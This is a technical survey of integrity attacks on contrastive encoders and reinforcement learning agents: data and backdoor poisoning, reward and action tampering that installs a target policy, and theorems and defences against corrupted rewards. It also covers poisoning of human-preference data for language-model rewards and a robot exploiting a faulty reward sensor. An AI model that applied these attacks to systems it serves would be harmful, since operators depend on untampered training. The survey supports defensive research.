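# Integrity attacks on unsupervised representation learning and on reinforcement learning agents

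## What encoders and agents learn from, and how it can be corrupted

An integrity attack deliberately corrupts a machine-learning system's data, feedback or observations so that the system behaves wrongly while appearing to work as designed. The best-known form is poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the data a model trains on. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the first known case to 2006, when researchers poisoned a program that wrote signatures for computer worms. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) noted that for years afterwards the targets were almost always classifiers, which learn from labeled examples, such as emails marked as spam or not spam.

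An encoder turns an input such as an image into a list of numbers, called a representation, for other models to use. It can train on unlabeled data. A reinforcement learning agent, such as the controller of a robot, also learns without labels. It learns by trial and error from a reward, which is a number that scores what it has just done.

### Training an encoder without labels

In self-supervised learning, the training task comes from the data itself. In contrastive learning, a common variety, two random crops of the same photograph of a dog might form a positive pair, while crops from other photographs serve as negatives. Training adjusts the encoder so that the two crops in the positive pair have representations similar to each other and different from those of the negatives.

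The standard measure of success is the InfoNCE loss, which van den Oord and colleagues introduced in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). In a form close to that of *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026), it reads

$$\mathcal{L}(f) = -\,\mathbb{E}\,[\log p_0], \qquad p_0 = \frac{e^{s(u,v_0)/\tau}}{e^{s(u,v_0)/\tau} + e^{s(u,v_1)/\tau} + \cdots + e^{s(u,v_K)/\tau}}$$

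Here $f$ is the encoder, $u$ is the representation of one view, $v_0$ is that of its partner, and $v_1,\ldots,v_K$ are those of $K$ negatives. The function $s$ is cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for vectors pointing in opposite directions to 1 for vectors pointing the same way. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive constant, and smaller values make slight differences in similarity count more. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random draws of photographs and crops.

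The fraction $p_0$ is the probability of picking the true partner of $u$ from the $K+1$ candidates. Suppose there are two negatives and $\tau$ is 0.5. If the true partner has similarity 0.9 and each negative 0.1, the fraction is about 0.71 and the loss about 0.34. An encoder that gave every image the same representation would give a fraction of one third and a loss of about 1.10. The negatives are there to prevent this collapse by pushing unrelated items apart, as *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) explains.

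Van den Oord and colleagues showed that the score which minimises the loss estimates, up to a constant factor, the ratio $p(y\mid x)/p(y)$, which is how many times more likely the second view is alongside the first than on its own. The encoder therefore learns which things occur together. The loss does not distinguish patterns that reflect the world from planted ones, so an attacker can create a backdoor by making a trigger co-occur with a target object.

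A representation's numbers are hard for a person to interpret, so researchers measure its quality with a linear probe. They freeze the encoder, run labelled images through it, and fit a single linear layer on the results. For a representation $z$, the probe picks the class $c$ with the largest value of $w_c \cdot z + b_c$, and training changes only the weights $w_c$ and the offsets $b_c$. With 512 numbers per image and ten classes, the probe has 5,130 adjustable values. Because it can only draw flat boundaries, its accuracy on new images shows how well the encoder has already separated the classes. The probe also resembles one of the two standard ways to use an encoder, which is to train a small prediction head on a few labels (the other is to fine-tune the encoder itself). However, accuracy on ordinary images can reveal general damage to the encoder but miss a backdoor entirely.

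### Training an agent by reward

The usual model of an agent's task is the Markov decision process (MDP). Demontis, Gupta and colleagues, in *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, write it as $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, R, \gamma)$: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$, a reward function, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The return from time $t$ is the discounted sum of rewards, and the Q-function is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on:

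$$R_t = \sum_{i=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,i-t} r_i, \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[R_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\right]$$

In this example, a delivery robot at a crossing can wait or go, and the road is either clear or has a car coming. Each wait gives a reward of −1, after which the road is clear half the time. Crossing a clear road gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Going in front of a car ends in a collision one time in five, with a reward of −100, and otherwise gives the same reward of 10. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the policy is to wait when a car is coming and go when the road is clear.

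With a car coming, the Q-value of going is 0.2 × (−100) + 0.8 × 10 = −12. The Q-value of waiting, $q$, satisfies $q = -1 + 0.9\,(0.5 \times 10 + 0.5\,q)$, which gives about 6.4, so waiting is better. A real learner does not know these probabilities and must estimate the Q-values from experience, which an attacker can exploit.

Lei, Ye and colleagues (2023), in a survey organised around the parts of the MDP, give the example of a rival who changes a self-driving car's reward from +1 to −1. If an attacker flips the sign of the collision penalty in the same way, from −100 to +100, the Q-value of stepping in front of a car rises to 28. The learning algorithm still works correctly, but the robot learns to walk into traffic. An attacker could instead alter the transitions, by keeping cars coming so that the road never clears. Waiting for ever is worth −10, which is better than the −12 for stepping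 in front of a car, so the robot learns to stay at the kerb. Or the attacker could leave training alone and later feed the camera an empty road while a car approaches. The policy is still sound, but the robot steps out, and its expected return is −12.

### The threat model

A threat model specifies what an attacker can change, knows and wants. Researchers usually classify attacks by the attacker's knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing of its insides, and gray-box attacks fall in between. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but researchers assume it because, as Demontis and colleagues explain, it gives the worst case. An attacker with less knowledge often builds a surrogate, a stand-in for the victim, and hopes that attacks that work on the surrogate will transfer to the victim.

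The attacker's budget matters just as much. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) single out the fraction of the training data that the attacker controls, and note that a learner could hardly learn anything useful if the attacker controlled all of it. For rewards, the natural limit is often the total size of the changes, called the attack cost.

| What the attacker changes | When | What the attacker may know | Typical budget | Typical end |
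|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled data | Before training | From only where the data will come from to the encoder's full design | Share of the data; size of the change to each item | Poor features, one misread input, or a backdoor |
| Rewards | During training | From the passing states and rewards to the whole MDP and learning algorithm | Attack cost; share of steps | A target policy, failure to learn, or a backdoor |
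| Observations | During or after training | From the agent's visible actions to the weights of its policy | Size of each change; number of steps | A low return, a chosen state, or a backdoor |
| Transitions | During or after training | From what a bystander can see to a full model of the environment | What the attacker can move, add or block | A target policy, a chosen state, or a low return |
| Recorded data | Before training | Part or all of the records; perhaps the algorithm | Share of records; size of the changes | A target policy or a backdoor |
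| Human preferences | Before or during training | Often only the answers under comparison | Share of comparisons | A skewed reward, or a backdoor |

The last two rows concern agents that do not learn from live rewards alone. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent trains entirely on a fixed log of past behaviour. Human preferences are used when no formula for the reward exists. For example, people pick the better of two answers from a language model, and a second model learns to predict their choices and supplies the reward.

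### Three aims

Indiscriminate poisoning lowers performance on all inputs, which means lower probe accuracy for an encoder and a lower return for an agent. A targeted attack makes the model fail on one or a few inputs that the attacker picked in advance. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. The trigger can be a small patch in the corner of an image. Backdoors require more from the attacker. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) notes that the attacker needs access to the training data and then to the input at test time to place the trigger.

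The advantage of a backdoor for the attacker is that it is harder to detect. Vassilev and colleagues observe that indiscriminate poisoning usually does enough damage to show up in routine performance measurements. A model with a well-made backdoor can pass the same checks.

The word "targeted" can be ambiguous for attacks on agents. An attacker may want the agent to adopt a target policy in every state, which makes the attack's outcome precise but its reach very wide. Barreno and colleagues use the word only for reach. They call an attack targeted if it focuses on a particular instance and indiscriminate if it covers a broad class.

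### Two meanings of "integrity"

Older security writing also separates integrity from availability, defining both in terms of filters. For Barreno and colleagues, an integrity attack lets something harmful through, while an availability attack blocks something legitimate. In their spam example, an attacker can compromise integrity by sending harmless messages containing words from a planned spam campaign, so that the filter learns to pass those words. The attacker can compromise availability by sending spam full of everyday words, so that the filter starts to block normal mail.

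*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) later drew the line between integrity and availability differently, classifying indiscriminate poisoning as an availability violation and targeted poisoning and backdoors as integrity violations. The 2025 NIST text keeps that division. For predictive systems, it defines an integrity violation as interference that forces a system "to misperform against its intended objectives" and to produce the predictions the attacker wants. An availability breakdown disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to the service, and NIST includes poisoning that degrades a model on all samples in this category.

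The division between integrity and availability attacks is hard to apply to agents. Demontis and colleagues describe an attacker who rewards a car for driving on the left in a country that drives on the right. The car learns a consistent policy chosen by the attacker, which looks like an integrity violation under NIST's wording. But they classify it as an availability violation because the agent has failed to learn its legitimate task. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) instead treats backdoor, integrity, indiscriminate and availability attacks as four separate types.

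"Integrity attack" also has a broader usage. *Truth Serum* (2022) groups indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor attacks under training integrity, and OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, a security guide for developers of language-model applications, classes data poisoning in general as an integrity attack. Papernot and colleagues give the best reason for this usage. They argue that availability is ill-defined for a model in isolation and that attackers often pursue integrity and availability goals by similar means. Their examples of lost integrity include a feature extractor that produces a meaningless representation and an agent that acts unintelligently, the two kinds of victim discussed here. From here on, "integrity attack" has this broad sense and includes attacks that cause a general loss of performance.

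### Why the two victims belong together

Neither an encoder nor an agent has a trusted label for each example. Corruption enters through the raw data or the feedback signal, and the learner has no second source to check it against. An unlabelled photograph has no label to compare with the picture, and a reward of +10 comes with no independent record of the right action.

Some familiar defences depend on labels. Vassilev and colleagues describe one that drops a training example if adding it lowers the model's accuracy, but an encoder's accuracy can't be measured until somebody trains a probe on it. Cretu and colleagues devised a method for unlabelled network data, in which several models train on different subsets and vote on what to remove.

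A single system can contain both targets, an unsupervised encoder and a reinforcement learning agent. *Unsupervised Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes agents that use InfoNCE to compress their observations.

Unlike an encoder, which usually trains on a fixed collection of data, an agent takes actions that affect what it experiences next, so an early error can shape its later data. Defences for one also do not always work for the other. In *Adversarial Robustness in Unsupervised Machine Learning*, Mohus and Li (2023) reviewed 86 papers and found poisoning attacks on most types of unsupervised model, but few defences apart from differential privacy, which limits the influence of any single record. They also found that several methods from supervised and reinforcement learning did not carry over to unsupervised models.

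### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on these attacks comes from several kinds of work. A theorem covers every case that meets its assumptions, and can show that an attack must succeed or that no learner can do better than some bound, but a real system may not meet those assumptions. Controlled training experiments compare a poisoned run with a clean one, so they can show that the poison caused the damage and measure it, for the datasets and algorithms tried. Their results on defences deserve more caution, because a defence that stops known attacks may fail against one designed around it. Tramèr and colleagues, cited by Vassilev and colleagues, got past 13 published defences against manipulated inputs in this way. Tests on trained agents and robots show whether an attack still works over a sequence of decisions and, on hardware, through real sensors and motors, but they usually cover only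 a few settings. Observation outside the laboratory can establish that people attempt such attacks, or that a route into the training data is open, but it rarely allows a controlled comparison and misses attacks that stay hidden.

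## Theorems on when false rewards can install a chosen policy

An agent trained by reward settles on whichever policy appears to earn the most, so an attacker can install a target policy by reporting false rewards that make it look best. Since 2019, researchers have proved theorems on when this is possible and how much tampering it requires. The early theorems mostly show that the attacker can succeed. Later ones identify tasks in which no attack succeeds with little tampering, even against a learner with no special defences.

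### Rewriting a recorded batch

The easiest victim to analyse is one that learns from a fixed log of recorded steps. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) studies a learner that estimates rewards and transition probabilities from such a log, then computes the best policy for those estimates. The attacker can read the whole log, knows the learner's method and can change any reward, but leaves the states and actions alone. The attacker seeks the smallest change to the rewards that makes the target action's Q-value at least $\varepsilon$ higher than every other action's in every state.

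This is a convex optimisation problem, so a standard solver finds the attack that changes the rewards least. A solution always exists if the task has finitely many states and actions and the log contains every action in every state at least once. Every table of Q-values corresponds to exactly one table of rewards, so the attacker can install any policy by choosing Q-values that favour its actions and computing the rewards that produce them. For example, Q-values of $\varepsilon$ for each target action and 0 for every other action require rewards of $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$ for target actions and $-\gamma\varepsilon$ for the rest.

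The cost depends on how bad the target policy looked to begin with. Let $D$ be the largest amount, over all states, by which the best other action beats the target action in the clean data, plus the margin $\varepsilon$. If the attacker measures cost as the square root of the sum of squared changes, the cheapest attack satisfies

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\gamma)\,D\,\sqrt{n_{\min}} \;\le\; \text{cost} \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}(1+\gamma)\,D\,\sqrt{T}$$

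where $T$ is the number of records and $n_{\min}$ is the smallest number of records for any pair of state and action. In one of the paper's examples there are two states, staying put earns 1, moving to the other state earns 0, and the log has one record of each possibility. With $\gamma = 0.9$, always staying is worth 10 and moving once is worth 9. An attacker who wants the agent to keep moving, with a margin of 1, has $D = 2$, so the cost must lie between 0.1 and 3.8. The cheapest attack swaps the rewards. That makes four changes of size 1, for a cost of 2.

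The changes can be small relative to the data. Ma and colleagues diverted a simulated vehicle to a different destination by altering a log of 400 rewards. The changes had a total size of 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the rewards themselves, measured in the same way. Even in this early work, however, the form of the learner limited which policies the attacker could install. The controller's action was always a linear function of the vehicle's position and velocity, rather than an entry in a table, and the attacker could install only policies that were optimal for some quadratic loss.

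### Capping each change during live training

When an agent learns while it acts, the attacker has to alter rewards as they arrive. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) analyses such attacks on Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated Q-values and adjusts one entry after every step. It assumes the attacker knows the MDP, sees the table as it changes, and can add any amount between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$ to each reward.

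If no reward changes by more than $\Delta$, a discounted sum of rewards changes by at most $\Delta + \gamma\Delta + \gamma^2\Delta + \cdots = \Delta/(1-\gamma)$. Zhang and colleagues proved that the table eventually stays within this distance of the true Q-values, whatever the attacker does. The most the attacker can achieve is to lower the best action by that amount and raise the target action by the same amount. Let $G$ be the largest gap between the best action and the target action in any state where the attacker wants a change. Then

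$$\text{the attack fails if } \Delta < \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\gamma)\,G, \qquad \text{and can succeed if } \Delta > \tfrac{1}{2}(1+\gamma)\,G.$$

In the delivery robot example from the previous section, waiting when a car is coming was worth about 6.4 and going −12, so $G$ is about 18.4. An attacker who wants the robot to step in front of cars will fail if the cap is below about 0.9 and can succeed if it is above about 17.5. The theorems don't settle what happens between these thresholds, and at $\gamma = 0.9$ the upper one is 19 times the lower. Zhang and colleagues suggest defending against such attacks by designing rewards so that good actions score far better than bad ones. This only helps if the attacker's cap doesn't grow along with the rewards.

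An attack above the upper threshold may still take a very long time. Zhang and colleagues measure an attack by the number of rounds in which the policy given by the table differs from the target policy, rather than by the size of the reward changes. They first consider a non-adaptive attack, in which the change depends only on the current state and action. An agent that explores by making occasional random moves may need a long run of them in the same direction to reach a distant state. The time it needs to try every action in every state can therefore grow exponentially with the number of states, and the attack cannot finish sooner.

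An adaptive attack also uses the agent's current table. It rewards moves towards the most distant state that the attacker cares about, corrects the agent's choice there, and then works through the nearer ones without disturbing what it has already fixed. The number of rounds lost is at most

$$\frac{k\,|\mathcal{S}|\,|\mathcal{A}|\,H}{1-\eta} + \frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{1-\eta}\left(\frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\eta}\right)^{k} D_\eta$$

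where $k$ is the number of states the attacker targets, $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $H$ is the maximum length of an episode, $\eta$ is the share of random moves, and $D_\eta$ is the longest expected travel time between two states. In a grid-like world this is polynomial in the number of states, provided that the cap is large enough never to get in the way and that $k$ is no more than about the logarithm of the number of states. The restriction on $k$ is severe. With two actions and one random move in ten, the factor $(|\mathcal{A}|/\eta)^k$ is 20 for a single target state and 3.2 million for five.

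### Attacking without knowing the task

Zhang and colleagues assumed a white-box attacker. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies what an attacker can do if it initially knows neither the environment nor the learning algorithm and sees only the states, actions and rewards as they occur. The attacker targets $L$ learners, which work one after another on the same task for $T$ steps each, like a series of virtual assistants adapting to similar users.

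The attacker relies on the learners being good at learning. A learner's regret is the total reward the best policy would have earned minus what the learner earned. A no-regret learner's regret grows sublinearly, meaning more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average regret per round goes to zero. Such a learner tries actions that look bad less and less often.

An attacker who does know the MDP can exploit this directly with a method from the group's earlier work. The attacker leaves the rewards of target actions unchanged and lowers the reward of every other action just enough to make the target policy best by a margin. The attacker therefore changes no rewards while the learner follows the target policy, which it soon does nearly all the time. A better learner takes fewer non-target actions, so the attacker changes the rewards less in total.

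The black-box attack, called U2, must first learn about the MDP. It replaces the first few learners' rewards with 0 or 1 at random. This makes all actions equally good, but a competent learner has to try them all to establish that, and the attacker records the true rewards and transitions as it does. Once the attacker has enough data, it penalises off-target actions by an amount that would work in every MDP still consistent with the records.

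Rakhsha and colleagues define cost as an average per step, made up of the size of the reward change plus a charge $\lambda$ whenever the learner is off target. With high probability it is at most

$$\frac{k_0}{L}\,C + \left(\delta_{\max} + \lambda + m\right)\frac{N(T)}{T}$$

Here $k_0$ is the number of learners used for exploration, which grows only logarithmically with $L$, and $C$ depends on the scale of the rewards and increases very slowly with $T$. $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest penalty a fully informed attacker would need, $m$ is a tolerance the attacker chooses, and $N(T)$ bounds the number of off-target steps each later learner takes. Both terms go to zero as $L$ and $T$ grow, so not knowing the task puts the attacker at little disadvantage in the long run. The result assumes that every policy visits every state with some minimum probability. U2 also cannot be used against a single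 victim, and $k_0$ can be enormous, because part of it grows with the fourth power of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10,000 when $\gamma$ is 0.9.

*Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) removes the need for a population of learners by attacking a single learner over $T$ episodes of $H$ steps. The attacker estimates average rewards during the attack but never estimates the transitions. Whenever the learner takes an off-target action, the attacker reports a reward so low that the learner cannot make up for it in the rest of the episode. If the learner's regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$, the total amount of manipulation is also of order $\sqrt{T}$, apart from logarithmic factors.

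### Rewards that must stay within a range

That attack needs false rewards far below anything the task could produce, and many reward channels, such as star ratings, would not accept them. Rangi and colleagues therefore also studied attacks whose false rewards must stay between 0 and 1, like the true rewards, and proved that these attacks cannot install some target policies.

Their counterexample has two states and two steps per episode. At each step, the agent can stay or switch to the other state. Staying earns 0.25 in state 1 and 0.6 in state 2, and switching earns 1 from either. The attacker wants the agent to always stay, which earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 from state 1. The attacker can lower the reward for switching to 0 but no further, so switching to state 2 and then staying there always earns at least 0.6, which is more than the target policy earns.

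The proof depends on a rule that forbids the attacker from changing the reward for staying, because staying is the target action in both states. Without this rule, the attacker could easily raise the target policy's value to 0.7 by reporting a reward of 0.35 instead of 0.25 for staying in state 1. But the attacker would have to change the rewards by a total of 0.2 in every episode that starts in state 1, for as long as training lasts. If every episode starts there, the changes add up to 200,000 over a million episodes. The theorem rules out attacks in which the change per episode shrinks toward zero, but an attacker with enough money or patience may not need such an attack.

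Rangi and colleagues also showed that the attacker can succeed again by tampering with actions as well as rewards. Whenever the agent picks an off-target action, the attacker intercepts it before it reaches the environment, substitutes the target action, and reports a reward of 0. To the agent, every off-target action then seems to lead to the same states as the target action and to earn nothing. This works for any target policy and any learner with regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, again with total tampering of order $\sqrt{T}$, and the attacker needs no knowledge of the MDP. The total cannot be of a lower order in general, because one learner designed to resist corruption (the subject of the next section) withstands anything smaller. Tampering with actions while leaving rewards unchanged does not always work.

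### A complete condition for linear tasks

A counterexample shows that some tasks resist attack but gives no general way to identify them. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) provides a test that identifies them among linear MDPs, a large family of tasks.

In a linear MDP, a list of $d$ numbers $\phi(s,a)$, called features, describes each pair of state and action. At each step $h$ of an episode, the reward and the transition probabilities are both linear in these features:

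$$r_h(s,a) = \phi(s,a)\cdot\theta_h, \qquad P_h(s'\mid s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i(s,a)\,P_h^{(i)}(s')$$

The vector $\theta_h$ contains the reward parameters, and each $P_h^{(i)}$ is a fixed probability distribution over next states. The length of $\phi(s,a)$ is at most 1, and that of $\theta_h$ is at most $\sqrt{d}$. Because the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in the features, the Q-values are too. An ordinary table of states and actions is the special case in which every pair has its own feature. In general, pairs share features, so what the learner learns about one action changes its estimates of others.

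Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call a task attackable, for a given target policy $\pi^\dagger$, if an attacker can make any no-regret learner follow $\pi^\dagger$ in all but a vanishing share of episodes, at a total cost that grows more slowly than $T$. Otherwise the task is intrinsically robust. To find out which it is, one looks for false reward parameters $\theta_h^\dagger$ that give the target policy the largest possible margin:

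$$
\begin{aligned}
\varepsilon^* = \max_{\varepsilon,\,\theta^\dagger}\ \varepsilon \quad \text{such that}\quad
& Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) \ \ge\ Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,a) + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } a \ne \pi^\dagger(s),\\
& \phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\cdot\theta_h^\dagger \ =\ \phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\cdot\theta_h,\\
& \|\theta_h^\dagger\| \ \le\ \sqrt{d}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The margin constraint requires the target action to beat every alternative by at least $\varepsilon$ under the false rewards. The equality keeps the target action's reward at its true value, so the attacker doesn't need to alter the reward when the learner takes that action. The bound on the parameters limits the size of the false rewards. The margin constraint and the equality apply only in states that the target policy visits. The problem is convex, so a standard solver can compute $\varepsilon^*$. The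 task is attackable if and only if $\varepsilon^*$ is greater than zero.

Suppose $\varepsilon^*$ is positive. Whenever the learner takes an off-target action or enters a state that the target policy never visits, the attacker reports the reward that $\theta^\dagger$ would give. The equality constraint ensures the true rewards for target actions already agree with $\theta^\dagger$, so all the rewards the learner observes are consistent with one task in which $\pi^\dagger$ is the best policy. Each deviation adds at least $\varepsilon^*$ to the learner's regret in that task, so the number of deviations is at most the regret divided by $\varepsilon^*$. For a no-regret learner, this bound grows more slowly than $T$. The attack cost per deviation is bounded, so the total attack cost also grows more slowly than $T$.

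The argument in the other direction is by contradiction. Suppose $\varepsilon^*$ is negative and an attack succeeds with little corruption. The learner then follows $\pi^\dagger$ almost all the time, and the attacker corrupts only a vanishing share of what it sees there, so its estimates for the target actions are close to the truth. Since the learner keeps choosing those actions, it must also estimate that they are at least as good as the others. These estimates yield parameters that satisfy all the constraints with a margin of at least zero, which contradicts the assumption that the largest margin, $\varepsilon^*$, is negative. If $\varepsilon^*$ is exactly zero, the attacker can at best make the target action tie with another, but a reliable attack needs it to be strictly better.

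"Robust" here means only that at least one no-regret learner resists the attack, which is enough to refute the claim that the attack works on any no-regret learner. The proof uses a version of LSVI-UCB, a standard algorithm for linear MDPs, with stronger regularisation than usual. The attack might still succeed against another no-regret learner on the same task.

The condition also depends on whether the attacker needs the agent to follow the target policy in every state. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues report a margin of −0.1 for the two-state task of Rangi and colleagues (0.5 from staying minus 0.6 from switching), so an attacker who needs the target behaviour in both states cannot succeed. This margin assumes that false rewards stay between 0 and 1 and that some episodes start in state 2. If every episode started in state 1, the target policy would never visit state 2. An attacker who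 did not care what the agent did there could report zero reward for every action in state 2, and switching would no longer be better than staying.

The paper gives a two-stage attack for an attacker who does not know the parameters. Its cost is at most of order $T^{3/4}$, which is about 32,000 over a million episodes, compared with 1,000 for $\sqrt{T}$. The bound requires many more assumptions, including a particular type of learner and a known set of states that the agent never leaves. A task may still be vulnerable even if the two-stage method fails to find an attack.

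### Two one-step examples

When an episode has only one step, there is no future to consider and the condition is easy to check by hand.

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions with independent features, (1,0) and (0,1). The target action has a reward of 0.4 and the other has a reward of 0.9. The attacker leaves the target's reward unchanged but reports 0.3 whenever the agent takes the other action, so each off-target choice appears to lose 0.1. If the learner's regret after $T$ rounds is $\sqrt{T}$, it makes about $\sqrt{T}/0.1$ off-target choices, and the attacker lowers the reward by 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 each time.

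| Rounds | Off-target choices | Total cost | Cost per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 0.06 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 6,000 | 0.006 |

With a hundred times as many rounds, the total cost rises tenfold and the cost per round falls tenfold. Falsifying each reward by a larger amount would lower the total cost. If the attacker reported 0 instead of 0.3, the margin would be 0.4, and the learner would make only 250 off-target choices in 10,000 rounds. At a cost of 0.9 each, these would total 225.

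**Shared features.** Now there are three actions. Two have features (1,0) and (0,1), and the target has (½,½). For any parameters $\theta = (\theta_1, \theta_2)$, the target's reward is $\tfrac{1}{2}\theta_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\theta_2$, the average of the other two rewards, so it can never exceed both. If the true rewards are 0.9 and 0.1, the target's reward is 0.5, and the attacker can at best make all three actions appear to have reward 0.5. So $\varepsilon^*$ is zero and the task is intrinsically robust.

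If the attacker reports 0 for both of the other actions, a learner that fits a linear model will still estimate the target's reward as the average of its estimates for the other two, whatever the data. Algorithms of the LSVI-UCB type also add a bonus for uncertainty, and the target's bonus is never more than the average of the other two bonuses. So in every round at least one other action looks as good as the target or better, and the attacker has to keep falsifying rewards. This protection comes from the learner's correct assumption that the actions are related. A learner that ignored the features and kept a separate average for each action would estimate 0, 0 and 0.5 and settle on the target.

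### Testing the prediction on control tasks

Few interesting tasks are exactly linear, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested their condition on linear approximations of three standard simulated control tasks. They obtained the approximations with CTRL, which learns features for an agent by contrastive learning. In Half-Cheetah a two-legged robot learns to run, in MountainCar a car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, and in Pendulum the agent has to balance a pendulum upright. In each task, the attacker's goal differed from the designer's.

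CTRL produces a different linear version of a task each time it runs, and the computed $\varepsilon^*$ can be positive for one version and negative for another. For each task, the researchers collected 100 versions that the condition predicted to be vulnerable and 100 predicted to be robust. They attacked each version for up to 20,000 episodes, with full knowledge of its parameters, and checked whether the agent ended up behaving as the attacker wanted.

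| Task | What the attacker wanted | Predicted vulnerable: attack achieved it | Predicted robust: attack did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | Run backwards | 100% | 91% |
| MountainCar | Head for the opposite hill | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | Hold the pendulum at 90 degrees | 97% | 93% |

Attack costs also mostly matched the theory. The cumulative cost levelled off relative to a straight line fitted to the early part of the run in all the versions predicted to be vulnerable, and did not in 92 to 95% of those predicted to be robust. The condition therefore predicts well, but it more often marks a vulnerable version as robust than the reverse. The attack achieved its goal in 7 to 12% of the versions marked as robust.

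The paper acknowledges that the theorem's guarantee covers the learned linear version, not the original task. One task can yield both vulnerable and robust versions, so it makes little sense to call Half-Cheetah itself robust. The researchers got this variety partly by stopping CTRL early and tuning its settings by hand, so the vulnerable and robust versions may not resemble what a developer would normally end up with. Judging how well the condition predicts attacks on larger agents requires experiments that corrupt rewards in deep reinforcement learning, which a later section covers.

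In a separate test on artificial linear MDPs, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues added noise to the parameters and recomputed $\varepsilon^*$. Even a little noise in the features often changed the conclusion about whether false rewards could install the chosen policy, while noise in the transition probabilities never did. The heaviest noise in the rewards left the conclusion unchanged in at least 98% of cases when $\varepsilon^*$ was further than 0.1 from zero, and in 60% of cases when it was closer. Whether false rewards can take over such an agent thus depends heavily on the encoder that supplies its features.

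## Theorems on what a learner can guarantee from corrupted data

An attacker who cannot install a chosen policy can still make an agent choose badly, and faulty sensors can produce some false rewards without an attacker. Research on defence therefore has the broader aim of establishing how much true reward a learner can guarantee when some of its data is false. This amount depends mostly on what the learner may assume about the corruption.

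### When any reward may be false

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) analyses agents whose observed reward may differ from the true one. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function maps it to the reward the agent observes. In one example, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and gives the maximum reading, so the robot comes to prefer standing there.

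If every corruption function is possible, no learner can guarantee good performance. Any world with true rewards $R(s)$ has a mirror world with true rewards $1-R(s)$, in which a different corruption function produces the same readings, so the agent behaves identically in both. Over $t$ steps its true rewards in the two worlds add up to $t$, so it can't do well in both. Everitt and colleagues concluded that any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy. The robot can't solve the problem by avoiding the shower, because the reward for baking cakes might be the false one.

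Limiting the number of corrupt states is not enough either. Suppose that at most $q$ states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high rewards are common. For any $q$ of 2 or more, there are still tasks in which an agent that uses Bayes' rule to infer the true rewards has an average regret of $1 - 1/n$ per step, where $n$ is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, the regret is 0.99 out of a possible 1. The agent learns a state's reward only by visiting that state, so it has no other source to check a false reward against.

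The robot can regain the guarantee by checking a state's reward from other places, for example by asking a person in the kitchen how good it is to stand in the shower. Everitt and colleagues assumed that corruption depends on where the robot is when it asks, not on which state it asks about. They proved that if at most $q$ states are corrupt, the robot can learn every true reward in finite time, provided it can ask about each state either from a place known to be safe or from more than $2q$ places. In the second case a majority vote gives the right answer, so three places are enough if one state is corrupt.

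Without second readings, an agent can limit the damage by choosing at random among all states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, a method called quantilisation. If 1 of 1,000 states is corrupt, the best threshold is about 0.968. Because high rewards are assumed to be common, at least 32 states pass this threshold. At most one of them is corrupt, so the average regret is at most about 0.06. If 10% of states are corrupt, the bound rises to 0.53. This simple version works only if the agent can stay in any state. The general version requires estimating the value of every policy, which Everitt and colleagues considered impractical.

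### Working backwards from the attack

Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, made a much stronger assumption, that the attacker installs a target policy by changing the rewards as little as possible. The attacker reports the reward table closest to the true one, measured by the sum of squared changes, among those in which the target policy beats every other deterministic policy by a margin $\varepsilon$. The learner receives this false table and the true transition probabilities.

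Such an attacker stops as soon as the margin is reached. Policies that trail the target by exactly $\varepsilon$ therefore show where the attacker may have intervened, and the learner can work out which true reward tables would have led to the reported one. It then picks the policy with the best worst case:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{R}\ \rho_R(\pi) \quad \text{such that an attack on } R \text{ would produce the reported table}$$

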